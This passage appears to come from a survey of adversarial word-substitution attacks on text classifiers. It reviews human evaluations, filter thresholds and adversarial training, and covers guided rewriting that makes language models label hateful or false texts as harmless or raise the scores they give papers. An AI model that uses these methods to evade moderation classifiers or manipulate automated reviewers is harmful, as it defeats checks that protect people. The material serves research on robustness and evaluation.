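Dyrmishi and colleagues write that participants would put 28.14% of the rewrites in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. If readers mislabel any clear text at that same 11.22% rate, the gap would result if about 22% of the rewrites clearly reversed the original sentiment, or if about 44% were so vague that readers could only guess.

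Readers did little better than guessing when they labelled texts rewritten by BAE and CLARE. For four other attacks, all of which take substitutes from word embeddings, readers' labels were not significantly worse than on the originals. One of these four, Kuleshov's greedy attack, may have had an easier task, because the version in TextAttack can count a text as a success when the classifier's answer hasn't changed.

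Participants suspected most of the rewrites, and also about one original in five. They found 45.28% of the changed words in the rewrites they suspected, and 52.38% when they knew the number of changes. Picking words at random would have found roughly 20%, because the share of changed words was spread evenly up to 40%. Participants knew from the introduction that a program had altered some of the texts, so ordinary readers would probably notice less.

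The even spread also affects the comparison between attacks. FGA and IGA may change at most 20% of the words, while the other attacks' rewrites changed up to 40%. Texts with more changes looked more suspicious and scored lower on meaning, so FGA and IGA had an advantage on both measures. The limit probably didn't affect their label scores, which had no clear relationship with the number of changes.

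Dyrmishi and colleagues were probably mistaken in reporting that readers were less suspicious of rewrites with grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those without (73.0%). The survey question was whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "Yes" meant that it had no errors. If they counted "Yes" as a report of errors, the two figures are swapped, and bad grammar made readers more suspicious. The results for individual attacks also suggest this mistake. CLARE supposedly has the most errors when readers see its rewrites alone, but introduces the fewest when they compare the rewrites with the originals. BERT-Attack supposedly has the fewest errors when its rewrites are seen alone, but introduces the most in the comparison.

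### How a rewrite can keep its label and lose its meaning

Readers recognised the original sentiment in TextFooler's rewrites almost as often as in the original texts (85.9% compared with 88.78%). But readers in the same survey rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning at 2.47, about halfway between "Somehow" and "Almost". Workers recruited by Hauser and colleagues accepted only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions in context.

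These results are compatible because a sentiment label contains very little of a review's meaning. Several words usually show whether the reviewer liked the film, and TextFooler seldom reverses them because its counter-fitted embeddings keep antonyms apart. It can still substitute a word that fits a different sense of the original, or one that is only loosely related, so a reader can often tell that the reviewer is complaining but not what about.

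An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the difference between the two kinds of damage. A reviewer says that a film at its best resembles "a bad high school production of grease", meaning the musical, without the benefit of songs. They ran two attacks on this sentence:

- The genetic attack, which uses the same kind of embeddings as TextFooler, produced "a naughty high school production of lubrication" and replaced "without" with "unless". This hardly sounds like praise, but the comparison with the musical is gone.
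- BAE, which uses words that BERT predicts from the context, changed only "bad" to "great". The sentence reads well and still mentions the musical, but the verdict is now much more favourable.

The survey results for BAE fit this example. Readers suspected its rewrites less often than those of any other attack except FGA, so BAE would rank near the top if attacks were judged by how natural the text looked. But its rewrites were among the least likely to get the original label from readers.

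Most of TextFooler's successful attacks on sentiment classifiers reveal real classification errors, because people still see the original sentiment in the rewritten text. But many of the rewrites aren't paraphrases, so these errors don't show that the classifier fails on paraphrases.

### A competition with opposite rankings

In fact-checking, there is much less room to change the meaning without changing the correct label. The classifier reads a claim and a passage of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Changing 1990 to 1991 in either one can reverse the correct answer. For this reason, the organisers of InCrediblAE, the 2024 competition in attacking misinformation classifiers, chose fact-checking for their human evaluation.

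Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how they scored the six teams. The automatic score for each text was

score = (1 if the classifier's answer changed, otherwise 0) × BLEURT similarity × character similarity,

and they averaged it over all the texts. For the human evaluation, they drew 100 successful rewrites per team. Annotators saw each rewrite next to its original, with the differences highlighted, and chose between three answers: the meaning is preserved, the meaning has changed, or the text makes no sense.

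The table compares both kinds of result for fact-checking. The attacks targeted a RoBERTa classifier that the organisers had also trained on rewrites by BERT-Attack. The TextTrojaners team used BeamAttack.

| Team | Main changes | Answers changed | BLEURT similarity | Automatic score | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Words replaced or deleted | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |
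| OpenFact | Words replaced | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Palöri | Words replaced | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Lookalike characters, words replaced | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |

The human ranking is exactly the reverse of the automatic one, except for TurQUaz and Palöri. BeamAttack, which ranked first in the automatic evaluation, came last with human readers. They judged that 63% of its rewrites had changed the meaning and another 30% made no sense.

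BeamAttack takes its substitutes from RoBERTa's predictions for a hidden word. One rewrite changed the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to say that they "stopped being pants". The attack can also delete words, and *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* suggests this as a reason for many of the nonsensical texts. When several rewrites succeed, the attack keeps the one with the highest BLEURT similarity. The competition also used BLEURT, so its automatic score partly reflected this selection.

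The highest human scores went to teams that mainly replaced characters, such as the letter l with the digit 1. These edits leave the wording alone, which is probably why people found the meaning unchanged. The annotators didn't have to say whether the text looked odd, and the organisers point out that real readers might distrust a message with strangely shaped letters. Among the three teams that only replaced or deleted words, 7% to 14% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

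Human readers judged only the rewrites that changed the classifier's answer, so a fair comparison also has to count the texts on which an attack failed. SINAI changed the answer on half of the texts and kept the meaning in 99% of those cases, so it did both on about 50% of all texts. The same calculation gives about 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz and 7% for BeamAttack.

The 7% figure comes from 100 rewrites, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. All of them were fact-checking texts, and 96 had targeted the specially trained RoBERTa model. Nobody rated BeamAttack's rewrites of news articles or tweets, where a changed word may matter less, so the figure can't be applied to them.

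The annotators were six organisers and six competitors. One organiser and one competitor judged each pair, and another organiser settled disagreements. Before that step, their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed, though hardly enough to explain a gap between 7% and 99%. Przybyła and colleagues describe 600 pairs, but the label counts in CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* (2024) add up to 680. The share with preserved meaning is almost the same in both, at 48% and 47%.

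### What a sound reader test needs

A researcher who claims that an attack preserves meaning has to ask readers about meaning, even if they also ask about labels or naturalness. The researcher should also tell readers what counts as a change. For example, the competition's guidelines mention altered names, years and places, and Hauser and colleagues added a note to their form that a word can fit the context and still change the meaning.

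People should judge complete rewrites, rather than single substitutions from which the overall result has to be estimated. The rewrites should be a random sample of the attack's successes, drawn separately for each type of text, with as many changed words as the attack normally produces. Ten texts per group are far too few, because a researcher needs about 93 originals and 93 rewrites to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in correct labels from 70% to 50%.

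Dyrmishi and colleagues included unaltered texts to measure how often readers mislabel or distrust ordinary writing. They did not include a similar baseline for the question about meaning, so it is unclear what score a good paraphrase would have received on their scale. Adding pairs of texts with known answers would solve this, some with a harmless change, such as "sofa" to "couch", and some with a reversal, such as "good" to "bad".

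Readers comparing meanings should see both versions together with every change marked, because one altered word is easy to miss in a long text. Marking the changes may also make readers too critical of trivial edits, which is another reason to include harmless changes as controls. Readers who are asked to label a text or judge whether it looks suspicious shouldn't see the original first, because it would reveal the answer.

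*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes a test that separates these questions, though for a different kind of attack, in which someone plants paraphrased texts in a classifier's training data. Workers first labelled the sentiment. After a practice round with examples, they rated how similar ten paraphrases were to their original. Finally, they tried to pick out the altered texts, with untouched texts as a baseline.

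Studies should report the share of rewrites that received each rating, as well as the average. On a scale from 1 to 4, an average of 2.5 could mean that every rewrite was mediocre, or that half were perfect and half had lost their meaning completely. In the second case, half of the attack's successes would be usable.

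## How much attack success remains when meaning must be preserved

TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% when Morris and colleagues set its filters according to readers' judgements of meaning. Hauser and colleagues object that such filters also reject good rewrites, but the milder filters they tried lowered success almost as much. Recent studies of attacks on large language models used as classifiers report success rates from 0% to 100%, and none used readers' judgements to decide how much change in meaning to allow.

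### What readers thought of two well-known attacks

Morris and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge rewrites from two attacks, TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM. They drew 100 successful rewrites for each attack and type of text. Ten workers saw each rewrite beside its original, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree").

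TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 for preserving meaning, and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Both fell short of the minimum average of 4 ("Agree") that Morris and colleagues require. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The workers often disagreed. For a typical pair, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. The wording of the question probably matters too, and Morris and colleagues advise against using the crowdsourcing platform's ready-made form, which asks only how similar two sentences are.

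### Filters set by readers

Morris and colleagues then looked for filter settings that readers would accept. They first showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum word similarity from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. Keeping that setting, they generated rewrites at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 from each. At 0.98, the average rating reached "Agree". They also used LanguageTool to reject any swap that introduced an error it could detect.

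The sentence scores came from a BERT encoder trained on human similarity ratings. The 0.98 therefore can't be compared directly with TextFooler's 0.878, which is a USE score.

The stricter attack, TextFooler-Adj, kept TextFooler's search and targeted the same BERT classifiers.

| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success, TextFooler | Success, stricter attack |
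|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Even the stricter attack's successful rewrites don't all preserve meaning. An average rating of about 4 could include many rewrites that readers rejected, and the Yelp average is slightly below the required minimum. Nobody rated the rewrites for SNLI and MNLI, where changing one word can easily alter the logical relation between two sentences.

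Of the ten randomly chosen film-review sentences printed in the paper, TextFooler succeeded on nine and the stricter attack on one. In some of the sentences where only TextFooler succeeded, it had clearly changed the meaning, replacing "hardly memorable" with "just memorable" and calling a "powerful" story "pompous". In the sentence where both attacks succeeded, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and the stricter attack changed them to "clever traits".

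### The word filter does most of the work

Morris and colleagues removed the filters from the stricter attack one at a time to find out which one caused the fall. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Filters | IMDB | Yelp | Film-review sentences | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Without grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
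| Without sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

Removing the word filter raised attack success by 42 to 73 percentage points, removing the sentence filter by 18 to 31, and removing the grammar checker by less than 2. On IMDB reviews, the high sentence threshold of 0.98 stopped very little once the word filter was removed. The attack still had to meet that threshold and pass the grammar checker, yet it did slightly better than TextFooler itself.

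### A better search adds only a few points

TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's. But TextFooler also had a looser word filter, with a minimum similarity of 0.5 compared with 0.75, so its lead might not have come from its search method. Morris and colleagues settled this by running both searches with the same filters against BERT on film-review sentences. TextFooler uses the form of greedy search that ranks the words first, which takes less computation.

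| Filters | Success, greedy ranking | Success, genetic search | Queries, greedy ranking | Queries, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% | 77 | 3,226 |
| Stricter | 10.6% | 12.0% | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser filters. The genetic search needed about 42 times as many queries with TextFooler's filters and about 164 times as many with the stricter ones. Changing the filters shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for changing the search.

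A new attack that introduces both a new search method and new filters can therefore look like a big advance when its gains come only from looser filters. Morris and colleagues ask researchers to test the two separately.

### Do the stricter filters reject good rewrites?

Hauser and colleagues agree that most published attacks distort meaning, but they object to these thresholds. In their own survey, readers were more likely to accept word swaps with high word and sentence similarity, but they also accepted some with lower scores. A threshold set where the average swap earns "Agree" rejects all of those lower-scoring swaps. For example, if readers would accept 30% of swaps with a word similarity of 0.75, a minimum of 0.9 would still reject every swap with that score.

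One of the ten film-review sentences may be an example of this. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which flipped BERT's classification from negative to positive. Many readers would probably accept that swap, but the stricter attack found no rewrite for the sentence.

Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with several settings and no grammar filter, again on BERT classifiers. They didn't propose a threshold of their own. The sentence scores are USE similarities.

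| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Text compared with | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The largest fall, between the second and third rows, happened even though the thresholds did not change. TextFooler's standard implementation, like BAE, compares each new version with the previous one, so the text can drift from the original. Comparing every version with the original instead cut success on AG News from 85.0% to 25.0%. Morris and colleagues built their attack with the same library, TextAttack, so drift may also explain why their sentence filter had so little effect without the word filter.

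Even in the last row, which requires a word similarity of just 0.8, the attack succeeded on only about one text in ten. The high published success rates therefore depend on very loose filters, even if 0.9 and 0.98 are too strict. The table doesn't show how many of the rewrites in each row kept their meaning, because nobody rated them.

Both sides of the dispute can be right about what a success rate means. If every rewrite that passes a strict filter is faithful, the success rate is a lower bound on the victim's weakness: at least that share of texts has a meaning-preserving rewrite that fools it. The true share may be higher, because the filter rejects some good rewrites and the search misses others. If only some of the successes are faithful, the bound shrinks to

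success rate × share of successes that readers accept.

For TextFooler on AG News, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of successful attacks are valid, which makes the bound on meaning-preserving success 85.0% × 4%, or roughly 3%. Most of the rewrites counted in the 85% success rate change the meaning, so that figure overstates what the attack has shown.

The victim classifier could also be more vulnerable than the 85% suggests. A search with loose filters stops at the first rewrite that changes the label, even if one that preserves the meaning was also available, and word-swap attacks never try paraphrases that restructure a sentence.

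### Pursuing both aims at once

An attacker can also treat closeness to the original as something to maximise, without fixing a minimum in advance. HydraText, an attack by Liu and colleagues, uses word swaps and scores each rewrite on three objectives:

1. **Attack score:** 1 minus the victim's confidence in the correct class, or exactly 1 once the label has changed.
2. **Number of changed words:** the fewer the better.
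3. **Similarity:** the cosine similarity of the USE embeddings of rewrite and original.

Liu and colleagues motivate this with curves for four IMDB reviews, which they attacked with a greedy search that maximised only the attack score. As that score rose, the search changed more words and similarity to the original reviews fell, because it would choose a distant synonym over a close one if the distant one hurt the classifier more.

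HydraText keeps a collection of rewrites. One rewrite beats another if it is at least as good on both attack score and number of changed words, and better on at least one. Similarity counts only when two rewrites tie on both. The collection therefore never holds more than one rewrite with a given number of changed words. In each round, the search picks a member at random and makes three variants of it, one with each kind of change used in local search. It adds any variant that no member beats, and drops the members that the variant equals or beats.

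After the label changes, the search continues for successful rewrites with fewer changed words, such as five instead of six. It stops once it has tried every neighbour of the best rewrite or used 6,000 queries.

The same method works when the attacker sees only labels. The attack score of a failed rewrite is then the number of words it changes. Because one objective rewards more changes and another rewards fewer, when two failed rewrites change different numbers of words, neither ranks above the other. The search therefore tries random swaps until one changes the label.

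The table shows the results for three attacks on BERT, all with access to confidence scores. Each cell gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the average similarity. A rewrite with more than 25% of its words changed counted as a failure.

| Texts | HydraText | Particle swarm | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 100%, 3.7%, 0.85 | 99.9%, 4.5%, 0.77 | 99.3%, 5.8%, 0.79 |
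| Film-review sentences | 86.1%, 10.8%, 0.70 | 84.6%, 11.2%, 0.62 | 78.6%, 14.7%, 0.60 |
| AG News | 75.0%, 11.7%, 0.68 | 66.4%, 13.6%, 0.61 | 57.5%, 12.9%, 0.65 |

HydraText and the swarm attack used the same sememe-based substitutes, so the difference between them comes from the search and its objectives. HydraText had the highest similarity in all 15 combinations of victim model and dataset, and changed the smallest share of words in 14. It usually needed fewer queries than the swarm attack, but several times as many as TextFooler on longer texts.

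An attacker can therefore gain some similarity without succeeding less often, so the older attacks changed meaning more than they had to. But the rewritten film-review sentences still had an average similarity of only 0.70. HydraText sets no minimum similarity, so its 86.1% success rate doesn't show how often it would succeed under a strict standard.

Because of how HydraText ranks its objectives, it can also prefer a rewrite that reverses the meaning over one that preserves it. Suppose one rewrite flips the label by changing "good" to "bad", and another flips it with two perfect synonyms. HydraText prefers the first because it changes fewer words, without comparing how similar the rewrites are to the original. Only the list of substitutes can prevent this, by excluding "bad" as a substitute for "good".

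Some of the printed rewrites are very good. HydraText changed "disposable" to "expendable" in "as saccharine as it is disposable", while the swarm changed it to "convenient". Other rewrites change the meaning. A "terrific date movie" became a "glamorous" one, so the review no longer clearly praises the film.

Liu and colleagues asked five film fans to label rewritten film-review sentences as positive or negative and rate how natural they sounded from 1 to 5, but did not ask them whether the meaning had survived. The readers gave HydraText's rewrites the original label 77.78% of the time, compared with 66.67% for the swarm attack and 62.96% for a label-only genetic attack. The naturalness scores were 3.59, 3.18 and 2.96 respectively.

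The study's sample size is also unclear. The paper mentions 400 rewrites, but the three percentages exactly match 21, 18 and 17 out of 27. If each attack had only 27 rewrites, HydraText's lead over the swarm attack is three rewrites.

Another way to combine the aims is a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues define the reward for their trained attacker as

α × (drop in the victim's confidence) + (1 − α) × (USE similarity),

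where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the attacker chooses. With α = 0.5, an extra 0.3 drop in confidence makes up for a loss of 0.3 in similarity, so a rewrite that ruins the meaning can still earn a high reward if it fools the classifier thoroughly.

### Why stricter standards cost so much success

Attack success falls partly because a strict filter leaves few rewrites to try. Film-review sentences average 20 words, and the ranking search uses about one query per word. Under the stricter filters of Morris and colleagues, the search used 27 queries per sentence, which left roughly seven for substitutes, compared with about 57 under TextFooler's filters.

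A simple model shows how much this matters. If a text has N allowed rewrites and each fools the classifier with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

An attack that can use three substitutes for each of ten words has about a million possible rewrites, while an attack limited to one substitute for each of four words has 15. If one rewrite in 1,000 fools the classifier, the first attack almost certainly succeeds, while the second succeeds only 1.5% of the time. The real difference is smaller because rewrites of the same text resemble each other.

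The rest of the drop comes from attacks that should never have counted as successes, because the search had found texts that the loose filter wrongly accepted as preserving meaning. A stricter filter rejects these texts, which lowers the reported success rate without making the classifier more robust.

Better paraphrasing could recover only the attack successes lost because too few faithful rewrites were available. A program that restructures sentences well can offer many faithful versions of a text even when none of its words has a close synonym. A more accurate filter would also help, by accepting good rewrites that current filters reject. Neither improvement should restore successes that depended on a changed meaning. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would fare against paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning and grammar. The available studies don't measure how much each cause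 contributes to the fall in attack success. Measuring that would require readers to judge the rewrites that the filters rejected as well as those they accepted.

### Large language models as classifiers

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the victim is often a language model prompted to pick a label for a text. The table gives the range of success rates across datasets and the standard the rewrites had to meet. In the last row, the victims are language models that score scientific papers.

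| Study | Victim | Attack | Success | Standard for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sultana | GPT-4o | Guided rewriting | 47–97% | Score of at least 7 from GPT-4o |
| Sultana | Llama 3 (70B) | Guided rewriting | 61–100% | Score of at least 6 from Llama |
| Sultana | Both | Unguided edits and paraphrases | 0–1% | None |
| Liang | Gemma 3 | Word swaps | 35–89% | Limit on changed words |
| Liang | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Word swaps | 4–46% | Limit on changed words |
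| Lin | Four models | Word swaps | 71–92% | BERTScore, measured afterwards |

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) rewrote spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and fake news to try to make a classifier label them harmless. In their guided attack, one language model writes an explanation of the classifier's label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original. If the label hasn't changed or the score is too low, the process repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds.

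By contrast, PromptAttack's unguided edits almost never worked, even though Sultana and colleagues had switched off its filters. PromptAttack asks a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, without telling it why the victim model gave its answer. Small random changes don't seem to affect these models much.

Much of the guided attack's success may come from real changes in meaning. Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewrites and found hateful and toxic texts that had become less aggressive, and false news claims with invented scenarios that still got high similarity scores. Llama also gave high scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original. If a hateful post is no longer hateful after rewriting, a classifier that labels it harmless is correct. The 97% success rate was for hate speech, where this problem is most serious, so it probably overstates GPT-4o's weakness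 considerably.

Word swaps guided by a search can fool language models. The label-only attack by Liang and colleagues requires no minimum similarity between the original and altered text. Within 100 queries per text, it fooled a small version of Qwen2.5 on 16.1% of Yelp reviews when the model had only a prompt, and on 3.9% after fine-tuning on the task.

On questions from Yahoo, the same attack changed the prompted model's answer 93.5% of the time while altering about 1% of the words. All seven rival attacks succeeded at least 82.7% of the time. When nearly any small edit changes the label, the classifier was probably close to undecided before the edit. Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 46.2%. Participants in the paper's human study judged which attack picked more reasonable words to change, but not whether the changes preserved meaning.

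In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on papers that a language model scored. The rewritten sentences had an average BERTScore of more than 0.98. But in one of the paper's examples, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses a technical claim. The researchers also tested whether the changes were noticeable by asking human readers to find the altered papers and passages.

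The study also defines success generously. An attack succeeds if the total of eight scores, each out of 10, rises by at least one point. The models answered with some randomness, and the attack kept the best of roughly 50 attempts, so a rise of one point could be luck. The average rise was larger, between 2.4 and 4.7 points. Scoring each unchanged paper 50 times and taking the best result would have shown how much of the rise was due to chance.

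None of these studies used human judgement to set its threshold for preserved meaning. Wang and colleagues, who also attack language models, use a different measure, T5 embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.94. Kaneko came closest in the attack on model reviewers, where three students rated the meaning of finished rewrites, but their ratings didn't set the attack's threshold. All the victim models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better or worse.

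### How to report a result

A single success rate hides the standard behind it. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of attacks on models that describe images, instead plots success for every similarity threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The same format suits text. For a required meaning score t, let

S(t) = texts with a label-changing rewrite that scores at least t / texts attacked.

The curve of S(t) against t can only fall as the standard rises. Readers' ratings are the best measure of meaning, because automatic scores have the weaknesses that attacks exploit.

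In an invented example, a tester runs two attacks on the same 200 correctly classified reviews. Attack A has loose filters and attack B strict ones. Ten readers rate every successful rewrite from 1 to 5 for how well it preserves the meaning.

| Minimum average rating | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 160 (80%) | 44 (22%) |
| 3 | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| 4 | 12 (6%) | 30 (15%) |

Without a standard for preserving meaning, A looks almost four times as strong as B. If readers have to agree that the meaning survived, B finds more than twice as many errors as A. The curves cross, so which attack is better depends on how strict the standard is. The best lower bound on the classifier's weakness from either attack alone is B's 15%, but with only 200 reviews, the true figure for B could be from about 11% to 21%.

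Attack A's figure at a rating of 4 is low partly because of how the tester drew its curve. The search stopped at the first rewrite that changed the label, and readers judged only that one. Another search with stricter filters might find faithful rewrites for some of the other reviews. Repeated runs at different settings therefore give a fairer curve than sorting the results of a single run.

Papers also need to state the denominator of the attack success rate. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successes by all test texts, including those the classifier had already got wrong. The usual definition divides by only the texts the classifier got right. If a classifier is right on 600 of 1,000 texts and an attack flips 300 of them, the success rate is 30% by the paper's definition and 50% by the usual one.

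Other researchers can repeat the measurement only if the report also gives the query budget and the exact filters. For a sentence filter, the report needs to include the encoder, the threshold, the length of text compared and whether the text is compared with the original. When Hauser and colleagues changed only the last of these settings, attack success on AG News fell by 60 percentage points.

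## Retraining classifiers on the rewritten texts

A common defence against rewording attacks is adversarial training, which adds rewrites to the classifier's training data. Lei and colleagues retrained six networks this way, and all six became harder to fool, though the attack still succeeded about half the time. Morris and colleagues found that adversarial training had no significant effect on BERT.

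### Rewrites as training data

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run an attack on some of the training texts.
2. Give each successful rewrite the label of its original.
3. Train the classifier on the originals and the rewrites together.
4. Attack the new classifier and compare its after-attack accuracy with the old one's.

The last step requires a new attack on the retrained classifier, because it may have learned only the old rewrites, and a new search may find others that fool it.

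A more thorough version keeps generating rewrites during training, so that they target the classifier's current weaknesses. Ideally, training would choose the parameters θ that

minimise the average, over training texts x with label y, of max L(θ, x′, y),

where the maximum is over all allowed rewrites x′ of x. The loss L grows as the classifier gives the label y less probability. Finding the worst rewrite is as hard as finding the best attack, so in practice the training uses whatever rewrite the attack finds.

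The formula applies the original text's label, y, to every allowed rewrite, on the assumption that the label is still correct. TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" in a positive film review to "terribly jointed portrayals". If this rewrite is added to the training data as a positive review, the classifier learns to associate "terribly" with positive reviews.

Mislabelled rewrites damage a naive Bayes classifier by changing the weights it gives to words. A word that appears in 2% of negative reviews and 0.1% of positive ones has a weight of log 20, or about 3, towards "negative". If mislabelled rewrites raise the share of positive training reviews containing the word to 0.4%, its weight falls to log 5, or about 1.6. The classifier then gives the word less weight in ordinary reviews too.

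Bad labels can also make the defence look better than it is. A classifier that learns to ignore the difference between "beautifully" and "terribly" will resist more attacks, even though that difference should affect its prediction. Higher after-attack accuracy is therefore evidence of a better defence only if the labels are still correct for the rewritten test texts.

### Six networks that improved

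Lei and colleagues attacked a random 20% of their training texts with their combined sentence and word attack. They added the rewrites to the training data with what they call "corrected labels" and retrained each network.

| Network and task | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | After-attack accuracy, before and after | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, news | 93.3%, 94.5% | 16.5%, 32.7% | 65% |
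| LSTM, spam | 99.7%, 99.5% | 31.1%, 50.1% | 50% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4%, 97.3% | 30.0%, 46.7% | 52% |
| Convolutional, news | 93.1%, 93.8% | 35.4%, 40.0% | 57% |
| Convolutional, spam | 99.1%, 99.2% | 48.6%, 54.2% | 45% |
| Convolutional, Yelp | 93.6%, 94.9% | 23.1%, 44.4% | 53% |

After-attack accuracy rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in four cases and by about 5 in the other two. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. On news, for example, the LSTM gained 1.2 points, which means it classified a net 12 more of the 1,000 test articles correctly.

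Lei and colleagues describe this experiment in one paragraph and don't say whether they generated new attacks against the retrained networks or reused the old rewrites, which would be an easier test. They also give a single figure for each network, with no repeated runs.

### No significant change for BERT

Morris and colleagues ran two attacks on the 9,595 film-review sentences in their training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful rewrites, and a stricter attack, whose filters were based on readers' ratings, produced 825. They added each set of rewrites to a separate copy of the training data, then trained BERT five times on each copy and five times on the original data.

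Retraining BERT on TextFooler's rewrites slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while retraining it on the stricter attack's rewrites slightly raised it. We would expect this if many of TextFooler's rewrites had the wrong label, but the effects were small. When Morris and colleagues ran both attacks again on 1,000 test sentences, they found that neither set of rewrites had significantly changed BERT's robustness.

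The result agrees with what Alzantot and colleagues reported for their genetic attack, but contradicts the improvement that the TextFooler paper reported. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and even between stages of the same run. They suggest that the TextFooler result may have come from training one model per dataset and happening to get a robust one.

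### What could explain the difference

Some large gains could be due to chance. If after-attack accuracy varied between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a comparison of one ordinary run with one retrained run would show a rise of 7 points or more about one time in six, even if retraining had no effect. With the same variation and five runs of each kind, a difference would have to exceed about 7 points to be statistically significant, so Morris and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit.

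Chance is a poor explanation for all of Lei and colleagues' results, though. If retraining did nothing and the runs were independent, the probability of all six networks improving would be only one in 64. The number of rewrites doesn't explain the difference either, since their news LSTM gained 16 points from at most about 1,070 rewrites, while BERT didn't improve significantly with 7,382.

The effect of retraining may depend on the type of network. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compares several defences for older networks like those of Lei and colleagues. In one case, adversarial training raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 74.0%, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 89.7% to 84.8%.

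BERT-type models can also become harder to attack, especially if new rewrites are generated throughout training. On AG News, Hauser and colleagues cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 56.2% by training on a fixed set of 103,026 TextFooler rewrites, and to 34.5% by generating new adversarial examples throughout training. On Yelp, TextFooler's success rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1% after training on a fixed set of 179,335 rewrites, but fell to 59.5% when new examples were generated throughout.

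Hauser and colleagues suggest that the fixed set failed on Yelp because the reviews are too easy to attack. In that set, 26% of the rewrites changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. The retraining data may therefore have included too few of the larger changes that TextFooler can make.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, used the same collection of film-review sentences as Morris and colleagues. They trained DistilBERT on new TextFooler rewrites in each of four rounds, and its accuracy under that attack rose from 5.5% to 17.7%. Using new rewrites in each round could explain the gain, because a fixed set exposes only the original model's weaknesses. But the models and training schedules also differed, and neither Hauser and colleagues nor Dyrmishi and colleagues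 report repeated training runs.

### Random substitutions and a vote

Running an attack on a whole training set is slow. Hauser and colleagues needed 45 to 57 hours to build a fixed set of rewrites and train on it, and 108 to 160 hours when they generated new examples throughout training. Ordinary training took about half an hour or less. They therefore developed a faster defence that replaces words at random instead of searching for changes that fool the classifier.

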